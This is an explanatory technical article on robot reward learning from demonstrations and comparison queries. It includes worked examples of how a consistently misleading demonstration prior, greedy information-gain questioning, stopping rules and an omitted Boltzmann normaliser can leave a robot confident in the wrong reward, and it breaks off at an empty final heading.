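# Misleading demonstrations in reward learning, and why later comparison questions may fail to correct them

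## How a robot learns a reward from demonstrations and then from comparisons

In reward learning, a branch of robotics and machine learning, a robot infers what a person wants from what that person does. The robot represents the goal as a reward function, a rule that gives every possible behaviour a score, and then looks for behaviour that scores well. Engineers can write this rule by hand, but the robot sometimes behaves strangely as a result. In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) describe a simulated robot that had to slide a block across a table but slid the table instead, and a simulated car that was rewarded for high speed and spun in circles.

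Robots commonly learn a reward from two kinds of human input. A person can demonstrate the task, either by moving the robot's arm by hand (kinesthetic teaching) or by steering it with a joystick or keyboard. The robot can also show two behaviours and ask which one the person prefers. A widely used method starts with demonstrations, and the robot then uses the belief it formed from them to choose its comparison questions. If the demonstrations mislead in a consistent way, the robot can start the comparisons confident in the wrong reward, and may never ask the question that would reveal the mistake.

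### Trajectories, features and reward weights

A trajectory, written ξ, is one complete run of behaviour from start to finish. A feature is a measured aspect of it. In the driving simulator that Palan and colleagues used, the features are the car's distance from the centre of the lane, its speed, its heading angle and its distance to other vehicles. Adding up each feature over the time steps of the trajectory gives a short list of numbers, Φ(ξ), and the reward is a weighted sum of that list:

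R(ξ) = w · Φ(ξ) = w₁Φ₁(ξ) + w₂Φ₂(ξ) + … + wₖΦₖ(ξ)

The numbers w are the reward weights. A feature with a positive weight counts in favour of a behaviour, and one with a negative weight counts against it. The designer chooses the features in advance and the robot can measure them, so only w is unknown. This is a strong simplification, because if the person cares about something that no feature measures, no choice of w can express it.

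By convention, the norm of w is at most 1, meaning the squares of the weights sum to at most 1. Every candidate is then a point in a ball of radius 1. This limit loses little because doubling all the weights doesn't change the ranking of trajectories. The best behaviour depends only on the direction of w, while its length affects the model's predicted probability that a person will pick the better option.

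### From demonstrations to a belief

People do not demonstrate perfectly, so the robot needs a model of how a demonstration relates to the reward behind it. The usual one is the Boltzmann model, in which better trajectories are exponentially more likely:

P(ξ | w) = exp(β w·Φ(ξ)) / Σ exp(β w·Φ(ξ′))

The sum in the denominator runs over the choice set, which is all the trajectories ξ′ that the learner assumes the person could have shown. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat both demonstrations and comparisons as choices from a set. The learner has to guess this set for a demonstration, whereas the person sees all of it in a comparison. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can lead to a worse reward.

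The rationality coefficient β expresses how reliably the robot assumes the person acts on the reward. At β = 0, the robot assumes the person moves at random. At β = 1, a trajectory with one more unit of reward than another is about 2.7 times as likely, and at β = 3 it is about 20 times as likely. Ramachandran and Amir, who introduced this probabilistic approach to inferring rewards from behaviour in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe their version of the parameter as the degree of confidence in the expert's ability to choose well. In the basic method, the designer sets β beforehand, and the robot does not revise it when the demonstrations are poor.

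Bayes' rule then turns the demonstrations into a belief. Before seeing anything, the robot treats every w in the ball as equally plausible. It multiplies that flat belief by the probability of the demonstrations under each w. If the L demonstrations are independent of one another once w is fixed, their joint probability is a product, and a product of exponentials is the exponential of a sum:

b⁰(w) ∝ exp(β w · [Φ(ξ₁) + Φ(ξ₂) + … + Φ(ξ_L)])

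This is the demonstration prior, the belief that the robot holds after the demonstrations and before any question.

The expression above simplifies the Boltzmann model by leaving out its denominator, which changes with w. The simplified expression favours weights that point the same way as the summed features, regardless of what else the person could have shown. The zero point of a feature therefore matters. If the designer records speed as a number that is always positive, even a slow demonstration pushes the weight on speed upwards. The designer can avoid this only by measuring speed from a sensible midpoint.

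The independence assumption matters more for what follows. Suppose one demonstration makes some weights w twice as plausible as a rival w′. Ten demonstrations with the same features then make w 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as plausible as w′. This is reasonable if the errors in each demonstration are independent of the errors in the others. But if the person made one mistake and repeated it nine times out of habit, the robot becomes just as confident, because it counts one piece of evidence ten times.

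### From answers to a sharper belief

A comparison query Q shows two trajectories, ξ₁ and ξ₂, and asks which one the person prefers. The standard model of the answer is the Boltzmann model again, with a choice set of two:

P(ξ₁ | Q, w) = exp(w·Φ(ξ₁)) / [exp(w·Φ(ξ₁)) + exp(w·Φ(ξ₂))]

The model for comparisons keeps the denominator. The probability of an answer depends only on the difference between the two trajectories' feature lists, so a feature with the same value in both drops out, and the answer gives no direct evidence about its weight. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid world that contains a rug and a goal. If both paths reach the goal but only one crosses the rug, the answer is informative about the rug but not the goal.

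After each answer the robot multiplies its current belief by the probability of that answer and rescales:

bⁱ⁺¹(w) ∝ P(answer | Q, w) · bⁱ(w)

If the person were perfectly reliable, each answer would divide the ball of weights along a flat plane and rule out all the weights on one side. Under the noisy model, an answer only makes those weights less probable, never impossible. The demonstration prior also gives every weight vector a nonzero probability, so the robot can in principle correct any starting belief of this form.

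The remaining choice is which query to ask. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, had the robot pick the query expected to remove the most volume from the space of candidate weights, and Palan and colleagues kept that rule. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, proved that it has an embarrassing optimum: a query that shows the same trajectory twice scores as well as any query can. They replaced it with information gain, which is the robot's uncertainty about the answer minus the person's own:

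gain(Q) = H(answer | Q, b) − average over w of H(answer | Q, w)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has 0. The first term is the entropy of the robot's overall prediction, which pools all its candidate weights. The second term is how unsure a person with exactly one candidate's weights would be, averaged over the robot's belief about the candidates.

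The paper gives the example of a car learning how fast to merge, somewhere between 20 and 30 mph. It could ask whether the person prefers 24.9 or 25.1 mph. The first term is near 1 bit because the robot cannot predict the answer, but the second is also near 1 bit because the person can hardly tell the options apart, so the information gain is close to zero. A good query is one where different candidate weights predict different answers, and each predicts its answer clearly. The identical pair, which the older rule rated highly, gains exactly zero.

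The robot calculates both terms from its current belief, not from the person's true weights, which it is still trying to find. If it puts 99 per cent on one answer, the calculated gain from the query is at most 0.08 bits, whether or not that prediction is right. To choose a query, the robot draws a sample of weights from its belief, scores a large set of candidate queries against the sample (500,000 queries in some experiments by Bıyık and colleagues) and asks the best one. It looks only one question ahead because finding the best sequence of questions is computationally intractable in general. It can also set the minimum gain that would justify asking each query, and stop when no query meets its minimum. An overconfident robot may therefore stop too early as well as ask about the wrong things.

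### Why the demonstrations come first

Palan and colleagues named the combined method DemPref, and Bıyık and colleagues extended it into what is now the standard version. The robot first collects the demonstrations and forms the demonstration prior. It then repeatedly picks the most informative query, shows it, and updates on the answer until it reaches the stopping point.

Combining demonstrations with comparisons helps because each makes up for weaknesses in the other. A demonstration covers a whole task at once and gives information about every feature, but it is imprecise. The Stanford AI Lab's plain-language account of DemPref describes an experienced robot operator who tried to guide an arm to a target with a joystick, but the motion was choppy and the arm stopped short. The joystick has fewer degrees of freedom than the arm, so even a skilled person who knows exactly what they want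 may be unable to demonstrate it. It is far easier for them to pick the better of two finished motions.

A choice between two options gives the robot at most one bit of information. *APReL* (Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh, 2021), a paper on a software library for preference-based reward learning, gives the example of choosing between a car that speeds up at an intersection and one that slows down. The answer shows which one the person chose, but not how strongly they prefer it. Picking out one candidate from a thousand equally plausible ones takes about ten such answers, even if every question splits the remaining candidates evenly and the person never makes a mistake. Real reward weights are continuous and real answers are noisy, so a robot that starts from nothing needs many questions, and demonstrations can replace the early ones.

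Bıyık and colleagues prove that collecting demonstrations before choosing queries yields at least as much information as the reverse. The robot does not choose the demonstrations, so collecting them later does not make them more informative, but it can choose better queries once it has seen them. The proof assumes that people demonstrate according to the Boltzmann model and measures information by that same model, so it offers no guarantee for demonstrations that break the assumption. In those cases, the robot can end up choosing its queries based on a mistake.

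Jeon and colleagues let a simulated robot choose freely between types of feedback, and they also found that demonstrations were best early on and comparisons were best later. This order is still in use. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) describes training on demonstrations and then fine-tuning on preferences as the typical combination. The baseline that Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) label "Standard" in *Asking Smarter Questions* starts with a prior learned from demonstrations and then chooses queries by information gain.

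DemPref's default settings already give demonstrations less weight than answers to comparison questions. Bıyık and colleagues set β to 0.02 for demonstrations, while their model of answers has an implicit β of 1, so a unit of reward counts fifty times as much in an answer as in a demonstration. For demonstrations that a computer produced without human noise, they raised β to 0.2. Lowering β in the demonstration prior has the same effect as tempering, which raises the likelihood of the demonstrations to a power below 1. But the discount applies equally to the features that the person demonstrated well and to those they got wrong. Even with this discount, Bıyık and colleagues caution that too many imprecise demonstrations might harm the result, as happened in one of their simulated tasks.

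### Random error and consistent error

Demonstrations can be wrong in two ways, and the arithmetic treats them very differently. Write the features of the i-th demonstration as Φ* + δ + εᵢ. Here Φ* is what the person would have shown if they could act exactly as they wished, δ is an error that is the same every time, and εᵢ is a random error that averages to zero. The sum that enters the demonstration prior is then

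L(Φ* + δ) + (ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_L)

The random part grows only with the square root of L, so after 100 demonstrations the random error in the average is a tenth of what it was after one. The consistent error δ has not shrunk, and the exponent that contains it is a hundred times larger, so more demonstrations make the robot surer of this error.

Whether an error is random depends on the feature being measured as well as on the demonstrator's hand. A hand trembling on the joystick pushes the robot's arm left as often as right, so the effect on the arm's average sideways position cancels out. But if a feature measures jerkiness, the same tremor increases it in every demonstration.

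The Boltzmann model accounts only for random error. In *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, Laidlaw and Dragan (2022) give the example of a person who walks to work by route A four days in a row, although route B is the shortest. Given that the person wants a short walk, a Boltzmann model still predicts route B for day five, because it treats each day's choice of route A as a separate random error. People are more regular than that, whether through bias, muscle memory or limited attention. Laidlaw and Dragan hold the reward fixed and predict behavior, whereas a reward learner has to infer the reward from behavior. Because its model has no term for habit, it counts the four walks as four independent signs that the person likes something about route A.

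The learner's model of the person is misspecified, meaning that no values of its parameters describe how the person really behaves. As data accumulate, a learner with a correct model becomes confident in the truth, while one with a misspecified model becomes confident in whichever parameter value makes the model's predictions closest to the data, as Jewson (2026) reviews in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*. Collecting more of the same data generally does not help. How far that value lies from the truth varies a good deal. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) shows that a slightly wrong model of the person can produce an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward, but that under fairly mild assumptions the error stays in proportion to the flaw in the model.

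Jewson also makes a more hopeful point, that the influence of a prior fades as data come in, unlike that of a wrong model. In the questioning stage, the prior is the belief learned from the demonstrations. Suppose that belief puts the odds at 1,000 to 1 against the true weights and in favour of some wrong rival. If each answer favours the truth by 2 to 1, ten answers make the two about equally likely, and further answers put the truth ahead. But this works only if the two candidates predict different answers to the queries, and the robot chooses its queries using a belief that gives the true weights little probability. The robot also gets few answers. In the DemPref user study, participants who trained a physical arm answered fifteen queries. The remaining question is when later answers correct a wrong start.

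## A worked example in which the robot never asks the question that matters

A small constructed example shows how a wrong start can survive the questions that follow it. Suppose a person steers a delivery robot down a corridor with a joystick. The joystick lags, so on every run the robot passes closer to bystanders than the person intends. The robot considers only three candidate rewards:

- A: the person wants the robot to go fast and doesn't mind how close it passes to people.
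- A′: the person wants it to go slowly and doesn't mind how close it passes.
- B: the person wants it to go fast and to keep clear of people.

B is the true candidate, but after the demonstrations the robot gives it a probability of only 0.001 and gives A and A′ 0.4995 each. Nine demonstrations with the same lag are enough to produce a belief about this lopsided, if the three candidates start out equally likely and each demonstration favours both A and A′ over B by 2 to 1. The odds in favour of A over B would then be 512 to 1, compared with 499.5 to 1 in the example.

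The robot can ask two questions. In the speed question, it shows a fast run and a slow run that pass people at the same distance, and asks whether the person prefers the fast one. Someone with reward A or B says "yes" with probability 0.9, and someone with reward A′ with probability 0.1. In the distance question, it shows a direct run that passes close to a bystander and a longer run that keeps clear, and asks whether the person prefers the direct one. Someone with reward A or A′ says "yes" with probability 0.9, and someone with reward B with probability 0.1. (In the Boltzmann model with β = 1, a probability of 0.9 means that the better run earns 2.2 more units of reward than the other.) The robot knows the correct values of all these probabilities, so its only error is its starting belief.

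### What each question is worth

Every candidate predicts its answer with 90 per cent confidence, so the person's own uncertainty, which the robot subtracts to get the information gain, is the same for both questions:

0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) = 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469 bits

For the speed question, the pooled probability of "yes" is 0.9 × 0.4995 + 0.1 × 0.4995 + 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.5004. The answer is almost a fair coin flip, with an entropy of 1.000 bits, so the gain is 1.000 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits.

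For the distance question, the pooled probability of "yes" is 0.9 × 0.999 + 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.8992. The answer's entropy is 0.4715 bits, so the gain is 0.4715 − 0.4690 = 0.0025 bits. The speed question therefore scores about 210 times as high.

The distance question scores low because the robot assigns B a probability of only 0.001, not because the question is a weak test. If B is true, the answer multiplies the odds of B against A by 9 with probability 0.9 and divides them by 9 with probability 0.1, which averages 0.8 × log₂9 = 2.54 bits of evidence for B. Multiplying that by 0.001 gives the 0.0025 bits the robot calculates.

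So the robot asks the speed question. Suppose the person says "yes" three times in a row. Each "yes" multiplies the probabilities of A and B by 0.9 and that of A′ by 0.1, so after three the unscaled values are:

- A: 0.4995 × 0.729 = 0.364136
- A′: 0.4995 × 0.001 = 0.000500
- B: 0.001 × 0.729 = 0.000729

They sum to 0.365364, and dividing by that sum gives the last row of the table.

| "Yes" answers so far | A | A′ | B | Gain from speed question (bits) | Gain from distance question (bits) |
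|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.95% | 49.95% | 0.10% | 0.531 | 0.0025 |
| 1 | 89.84% | 9.98% | 0.18% | 0.211 | 0.0045 |
| 2 | 98.59% | 1.22% | 0.20% | 0.030 | 0.0050 |
| 3 | 99.66% | 0.14% | 0.20% | 0.0035 | 0.0050 |

Now suppose the robot asks a question only if it is worth more than 0.01 bits, to account for the person's time. The first three questions it asks meet this threshold. After that, neither of the two available questions does, so the robot stops asking, 99.7 per cent sure of A.

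The robot never asks the distance question, whatever answers it gets. A "no" to the speed question exactly cancels a "yes", so the robot's belief depends only on which answer leads and by how many. It keeps asking the speed question until one answer leads by three. When B is true, "yes" reaches that lead first 729 times out of 730, after an average of 3.7 questions. In the remaining case, the robot settles on A′ instead.

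### Three ways in which the questioning fails

Three things go wrong in the example, and each could happen without the others.

The robot asks its questions within the region that the demonstrations support. By its own measure these are excellent questions, because they cut the entropy of its belief by 96 per cent, from 1.01 bits to 0.036. But almost all of that uncertainty was about whether A or A′ is right, and both are wrong. The distinction might not even affect the robot's behaviour. If a building rule fixed its speed in corridors, A and A′ would make it act the same way, yet the speed question would still score 0.531 bits. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) builds on earlier work by Wilde and colleagues to argue that minimising uncertainty about the weights may be the wrong way to choose questions when the goal is something else.

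The answers also don't help the robot distinguish the true reward, B, from the wrong one, A. Both predict "yes" to the speed question, so the odds stay at 499.5 to 1 in A's favour after three answers, and would stay there after a thousand. B's probability doubles from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent, but only because A′ drops out, and A's probability doubles too. A designer who checks the learned reward against the answers collected so far will find nothing wrong, because A predicts them exactly as well as B does. Better question selection alone wouldn't fix this. A robot that picks its questions at random has the same problem if few of the available pairs differ in how close they pass to people.

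The robot also stops too early. After three "yes" answers, the distance question is the more informative of the two, at 0.0050 bits against 0.0035. The robot would ask it next if asking carried no penalty, but the stopping rule prevents this. An older stopping rule would do no better. *A Dynamic Programming Algorithm for Finding an Optimal Sequence of Informative Measurements* (2021) traces greedy selection by information gain to Dennis Lindley, who proposed in 1955 that experimenters continue until they have gained a fixed amount of information. With a target of 0.95 bits, the robot would stop after the same three answers.

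### When the belief recovers

The example ends badly only if there is a penalty for asking or a tight limit on the number of questions. Without either, the robot asks the distance question fourth. Since B is true, the person will probably say "no", and each "no" multiplies the odds of B against A by 9. If the person gives the likelier answer each time, the odds go from 1 to 499.5 to 1 to 55.5, then 1 to 6.2, then 1.5 to 1, then 13 to 1. After seven questions in all, the robot is 93 per cent sure that B is true.

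Starting with a much lower probability for B delays this surprisingly little. If B began at one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the robot would ask the speed question six times and the distance question seven times, and would end up about 90 per cent sure of B. The number of questions grows with the logarithm of the initial odds against the truth. Giving the demonstrations less weight would reduce the number of questions, because B would start with a higher probability.

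The robot's belief recovers from a wrong demonstration prior if the true reward keeps some probability, the robot's model of how people answer is right, and it keeps asking questions that separate the true reward from the alternatives. Whether it recovers therefore depends on the question budget and the rules for choosing questions and stopping.

In *Curiosity is Knowledge*, Li, Parashar and colleagues (2026) give general conditions for this kind of recovery. They study a learner that picks each query by weighing information gain against an expected penalty, and prove that its belief converges on the truth under three conditions. The starting belief must have finite entropy, the observations must distinguish the truth from the alternatives, and the weight on information must be high enough that at least one available query is worth its penalty. The corridor robot no longer meets the third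 condition when it stops. Its best question would gain it an expected 0.0050 bits, against a penalty of 0.01, so it would have to value information about twice as highly to continue. Their bound on the number of queries is also proportional to the entropy of the starting belief, so it is lower for a confident belief even when that belief is wrong.

If the truth has no probability at all, there is nothing to recover. *Learning to Outgrow a Theory* (2026) proves this for a learner that can run two experiments. Its model has one unknown parameter, which affects the result of the first experiment. According to the model, the second experiment yields only noise around zero. In reality the second experiment would reveal a mechanism that the model leaves out. The expected gain from repeating the first experiment is

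½ log(1 + vₙ/σ²)

where vₙ is the remaining uncertainty about the parameter after n results and σ² is the variance of the noise. This gain shrinks as results come in but is positive after any finite number of them, whereas the calculated gain from the second experiment is exactly zero. A greedy learner repeats the first experiment forever.

The corridor differs from the hopeless case because B has some probability, so the distance question is always worth something and the value of the speed question eventually falls below it. A reward learner is in the hopeless case when the person cares about something that no feature measures. According to *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026), information gain can also favour questions that only look informative when the answer model is wrong.

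In practice, the tightest limit is often the number of questions the robot can ask. In the DemPref user study, the robot took about 45 seconds to generate each question, and several participants complained about the wait. At that speed, the seven questions needed to recover in the corridor would mean more than five minutes of waiting, even though that example has only two possible questions and three candidate rewards. Merker and colleagues compared starting beliefs in simulated household tasks and found that a better one generally helped most within the first ten questions.

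### The order theorem

Two theorems by Bıyık and colleagues might seem to rule out what happens in the corridor. Theorem 2 shows that demonstrations should come before questions, and Theorem 3 gives the stopping rule.

The proof of the order theorem splits the total information into two parts, what the demonstrations give and what the answers add to it:

I(w; demonstrations and answers) = I(w; demonstrations) + I(w; answers | demonstrations)

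Only the second part depends on the order, and a robot that has already seen the demonstrations picks its questions to maximise that part. For a single question, this argument holds. For a series of questions chosen one at a time, it also assumes that the best immediate choices add up to at least as much as the questions the robot would have picked without the demonstrations. Greedy selection doesn't ensure that. *A Dynamic Programming Algorithm for Finding an Optimal Sequence of Informative Measurements* points out that the best sequence sometimes accepts a smaller gain early to reach a larger one later, a trade that greedy selection rules out.

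The more serious limit is that I measures information using the robot's own model, so a demonstration that makes the robot confident in a reward counts as informative whether or not that reward is correct.

In the corridor, putting the questions before the demonstrations can lead the robot to ask the distance question, even though the true reward is the same. Before any demonstrations, the robot gives each candidate a probability of one third, and each question is worth 0.479 bits. Suppose it asks the speed question first and the person says "yes". The distance question is now worth 0.530 bits and the speed question 0.121, so the robot asks the distance question second. If the person says "no", the robot is 89 per cent sure of B. Adding the demonstrations afterwards would still shift its belief back to A, because Bayes' rule gives the same result for the same data in any order. But the robot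 would have an answer that contradicts the demonstrations, and a designer could notice the conflict. The robot never gets that answer when the demonstrations come first.

Bıyık and colleagues also tested the order in simulation, using one demonstration and 15 questions in four environments. They repeated each test with 100 random reward functions. The learned weights were consistently closer to the true ones when the demonstration came first, though the differences were small. The demonstration was always the available trajectory with the highest true reward, so the tests support the theorem for good demonstrations but don't show what happens with misleading ones.

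Later work has repeated the conclusion more readily than its conditions. Bıyık and colleagues write in their paper on the APReL software library that starting with demonstrations has been proved optimal. They build the library around that order, although users can leave the demonstrations out. Bıyık's doctoral thesis, *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), keeps the condition that people demonstrate according to the Boltzmann model and extends the proof to questions that carry a cost.

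### The stopping rule

Theorem 3 gives the rule that ended the questioning in the corridor. The robot subtracts each question's cost from its information gain, and should stop if and only if the best result is negative. The proof uses the fact that, on average, a question adds no more information after earlier answers than it would if the robot asked it now, because the answers may overlap. So if every question's cost exceeds its information gain now, the total cost of any number of further questions also exceeds their total expected gain.

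Like the order theorem, the rule measures information by the robot's own belief. The true reward doesn't enter into it.

There is also a gap that has nothing to do with wrong demonstrations. The proof covers a list of questions fixed in advance, but a robot can decide after each answer whether to continue. Suppose the corridor robot, instead of stopping, asks the distance question and continues only if it hears "no", up to three times in all. It gives the first "no" a probability of about 10 per cent. After that "no", B's probability would be 1.8 per cent and asking again would be worth 0.043 bits, more than four times the cost. After a second "no", B would stand at 14 per cent and a third question would be worth 0.275 bits. Weighting each step by the robot's own probability of reaching it gives an expected gain of

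0.0050 + 0.1016 × 0.0433 + 0.0116 × 0.2753 = 0.0126 bits

The expected number of questions is 1 + 0.1016 + 0.0116 = 1.113, so the expected cost is 0.0111 bits. By the robot's own estimate, the plan is worth more than it costs, yet the rule makes the robot stop at this point.

This happens because information gain is not adaptively submodular, according to Bıyık and colleagues. A measure is adaptively submodular if the expected value of a question can only fall as answers come in, whatever those answers are. Information gain meets this condition on average but not for every answer. In this example, a single surprising "no" makes the distance question more than eight times as valuable. Bıyık and colleagues state that greedy selection by information gain therefore has no theoretical performance guarantee.

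Their experiments with the stopping rule measured success as total information gain minus total cost, and by that measure the robot stopped close to the best moment in all four environments. To set the cost, they first ran 100 simulated users and looked for the point where the learned weights had levelled off, defined as agreement with the true weights staying within a band of 0.02 for three questions in a row. This definition required no minimum level of agreement, so a belief that had settled on the wrong weights would also count as levelled off.

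Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010), in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*, constructed a case in which greedy questioning does very badly even though every assumption holds. The learner must identify one of 1,024 equally likely numbers. One test reveals the position of a hidden switch, which alone gives no information about the number. Once the learner knows the position, ten more tests reveal the number's binary digits, one digit each. Other tests check whether the number is 1, whether it is 2, and so on. Checking the switch first and then the digits takes 11 tests. A learner that greedily maximises information about the number gives the switch test a value of zero, so it tries the numbers one by one and needs more than 500 tests on average.

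Golovin and colleagues also report that, when tests have no noise and the learner wants to identify one hypothesis exactly, the greedy rule needs on average at most ln(1/p) + 1 times as many tests as the best possible plan, where p is the starting probability of the least likely hypothesis. With p = 0.001, as for B, the factor is 7.9. But the averages are taken over the starting belief, which gives cases where B is true a weight of only one in a thousand.

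One guarantee does allow for a wrong starting belief. Cuong, Ye and Lee (2016), in *Robustness of Bayesian Pool-based Active Learning Against Prior Misspecification*, study a learner that chooses which examples a person should label, again without noise. They score it from 0 to 1 by how much of the probability its questions rule out. For one common greedy rule, they prove that the learner achieves at least 63 per cent of the best possible score, minus 3.26 times the distance between the assumed prior and the true one. That distance is the sum of the absolute differences in probability, and it runs from 0 to 2. Once it exceeds about 0.19, the bound falls below zero and guarantees nothing. As a rough comparison, suppose the delivery robot meets many people, of whom one in ten has reward B and the rest are split evenly between A and A′. The distance between those proportions and the robot's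 belief is 0.0495 + 0.0495 + 0.099 = 0.198, which is above that limit.

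## The reaching arm that learned worse from three demonstrations than from one

The corridor robot is an invented example, but Palan and colleagues came across a harmful demonstration prior in an actual experiment. They were testing whether demonstrations speed up the comparison stage. In one of their three simulated tasks, a robot arm learned more slowly from three demonstrations than from one. A program that knew the true reward produced the demonstrations, so the usual explanation of human clumsiness does not apply.

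### The three tasks

Driver is the highway simulator described earlier. In Lunar Lander, a spacecraft has to reach a landing pad, and the features are its angle, its velocity, and its average and final distances from the pad. In Fetch Reach, a robot arm has to reach a goal while staying low. Its features are the gripper's average distance to the goal, its average height above the table and its average distance to a box that serves as an obstacle. Palan and colleagues chose plausible true weights for each task by hand. For Fetch Reach, the weights were −0.6 for distance to the goal, −0.3 for height and +0.9 for distance to the obstacle.

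The robot received zero, one or three demonstrations and then asked a simulated person 25 comparison questions, which it chose by the older volume-removal rule. The simulated person answered according to the true weights, with some noise. Palan and colleagues ran each condition eight times and scored the robot by the cosine similarity between the true weights and its candidate weights, averaged over its belief. The score is 1 if the belief has settled on exactly the right direction and 0 if it favors no direction. A low score can therefore reflect uncertainty as well as error.

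| Task | Queries needed without demonstrations to match one demonstration plus 10 queries | Three demonstrations compared with one |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | 30 | Better, but only during the first 10 queries |
| Lunar Lander | 35 | Better |
| Fetch Reach | 20 | Worse |

One demonstration was as useful as 10 to 25 queries, which saves a lot of time when each query takes most of a minute. On Fetch, three demonstrations saved less time than one, though they were still better than none.

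### Who made the bad demonstrations?

Palan and colleagues call the Fetch result unsurprising. They argue that the robot received worse demonstrations on Fetch because good ones are much harder to provide there than on the other two tasks. Using more of these demonstrations concentrates the prior further from the true reward, which slows the comparison stage.

The part about concentration agrees with the arithmetic of consistent error. The part about difficulty needs more care, because nobody steered the arm in this experiment. A program used the true weights to search for the sequence of movements with the highest reward, so any flaws in the demonstrations must have come from the search rather than from a lagging joystick or a person's habits.

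The program that generated the demonstrations may well have made the same kind of error each time. It used model predictive control, which plans movements ahead with a model of the robot. For an arm with many joints, this search can easily stop at a local optimum, a plan that is better than similar plans but far from the best. When Palan and colleagues used optimisation to generate queries for the arm, the motions came out jagged, which they attributed to the problem's many local optima. If the search for demonstrations tended to stop at similar plans, three demonstrations would reinforce the error. Comparing the reward that the Fetch demonstrations earned with the best achievable reward would show whether this happened. With only eight runs per condition, the result could also be due to chance.

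There is a further possibility, which would cause trouble even if the search had worked perfectly.

### The missing denominator

DemPref's simplified formula leaves out the Boltzmann denominator (the normaliser), so the zero point of each feature affects the demonstration prior. For example, suppose the only feature is the arm's average distance to the goal, which can be either 10 cm or 30 cm. The person wants the arm close and demonstrates 10 cm, the best possible run. The robot considers two weights, −1 (close is good) and +1 (far is good), with β = 0.1.

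Without the denominator, the two candidates score

- w = −1: exp(0.1 × −1 × 10) = 0.37
- w = +1: exp(0.1 × 1 × 10) = 2.72

One perfect demonstration of staying close makes "far is good" 7.4 times as plausible as the truth, and three make it 403 times as plausible.

With the denominator, the robot also takes into account what else the person could have shown:

- w = −1: 0.37 / (0.37 + 0.05) = 0.88
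- w = +1: 2.72 / (2.72 + 20.09) = 0.12

The odds are again 7.4 to 1, but now in favour of the truth.

If the designer measures distance from the midpoint of 20 cm instead, the two possible runs score −10 and +10. The simplified formula then gives the right answer by itself, because both candidates have the same denominator and leaving it out makes no difference.

More generally, write Z(w) for the denominator. For L demonstrations with the same choice set, the two beliefs are related by

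simplified belief ∝ full belief × Z(w)ᴸ

Omitting Z(w) is harmless only if it is the same for every candidate; otherwise the distortion compounds with each demonstration. A constant offset c in the features multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by exp(β w·c), so it cancels in the full model. In the simplified formula it remains, adding L × c to the sum in the exponent, where a consistent human error δ would also appear. Three flawless demonstrations can therefore mislead the robot more than one does.

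*Inverse Reward Design* (2017), which infers what a designer really wants from the reward function they wrote down, describes the normaliser's job as calibration. With it in place, the learner does not prefer weights merely because they raise the reward of every trajectory. Callaghan (2023), in *Exploring Diverse Interaction Types for Human-in-the-Loop Robot Learning*, derives the slope of the log-likelihood for a model that keeps the normaliser. For a single demonstration it is

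β × [Φ(demonstration) − average Φ predicted under w]

The push on the weights shrinks as the predicted behaviour approaches the demonstrated behaviour. Without the denominator, only the first term is left, so the push never shrinks and the most plausible weights always lie on the edge of the ball.

Centring the features removes the offset, but it doesn't always fix the formula. Suppose the person cares equally about two features, and the arm can change the first by up to 10 units either way and the second by only 1. The best run then has feature values of +10 and +1. The simplified formula points the weights in that direction, 39 degrees away from equal weights, because it treats how far the arm can change each feature as how much the person cares about it.

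Leaving out the normaliser Z(w) saves the robot from computing a new sum over the whole choice set for each candidate w. Bıyık and colleagues sample weights with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which only compares the probabilities of two candidates. Any constant that both candidates share cancels in this comparison, but Z(w) does not cancel because it differs between them. *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions* (2023) sorts earlier work into three approaches: ignoring the normaliser, estimating it from sampled trajectories, and replacing it with the reward of the best trajectory. It acknowledges that ignoring the normaliser is reasonable in some settings.

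### Does this explain Fetch?

All three Fetch features are distances or heights. If the program recorded them as plain positive numbers, every demonstration would push all three weights upwards, even though two of the true weights are negative. The prior would peak at a direction with no negative entries. The closest such direction to the true weights puts all the weight on distance to the obstacle, and its cosine similarity with them is only 0.80, so no demonstration could move the peak closer than that.

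It could be much worse for a typical run. Suppose a good run scores 20 for distance to the goal, 20 for height and 30 for distance to the obstacle. These scores are made up, but the β of 0.1 is the value Palan and colleagues used. The peak of the prior then has a cosine of 0.19 with the true weights, and the odds against the true direction are about 28 to 1 after one demonstration and 21,000 to 1 after three. If each answer favours the true direction by 2 to 1, the robot needs 5 answers to overcome the odds after one demonstration and 15 after three. Palan and colleagues describe this kind of slowdown, and here it occurs without any fault in the demonstrations.

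The evidence for this explanation is mixed. The signs of the true weights make sense if the features are plain distances, because they would then reward the arm for being near the goal, low down and far from the box. But a program may not record a feature the way its name suggests. On Driver, the true weights are +0.5 for distance from the lane centre and −0.7 for distance to other vehicles. If those features were plain distances, the weights would reward a car for leaving its lane and closing in on traffic, so the program must transform them.

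The Lunar Lander result is harder to reconcile with this explanation. Two of the task's features are distances from the landing pad, and both have negative true weights. If the program recorded them as plain distances, more demonstrations should have made the results worse there too, yet three did better than one. The missing normaliser is therefore only a possible cause of the Fetch result. Rerunning Fetch with centred features, or with a normaliser estimated from sampled trajectories, would test this.

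In their later test of the order of demonstrations and queries, Bıyık and colleagues used a single demonstration because adding more tended to raise the score whichever came first, which would have hidden the difference between the two orders. Fetch was one of the four tasks, but their observation doesn't decide the matter, because either of two changes could have removed the harm. Each demonstration was the best available trajectory, so no search could get stuck, and the true weights were random, so a push towards large distances would have been right about as often as wrong.

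### What the β settings imply

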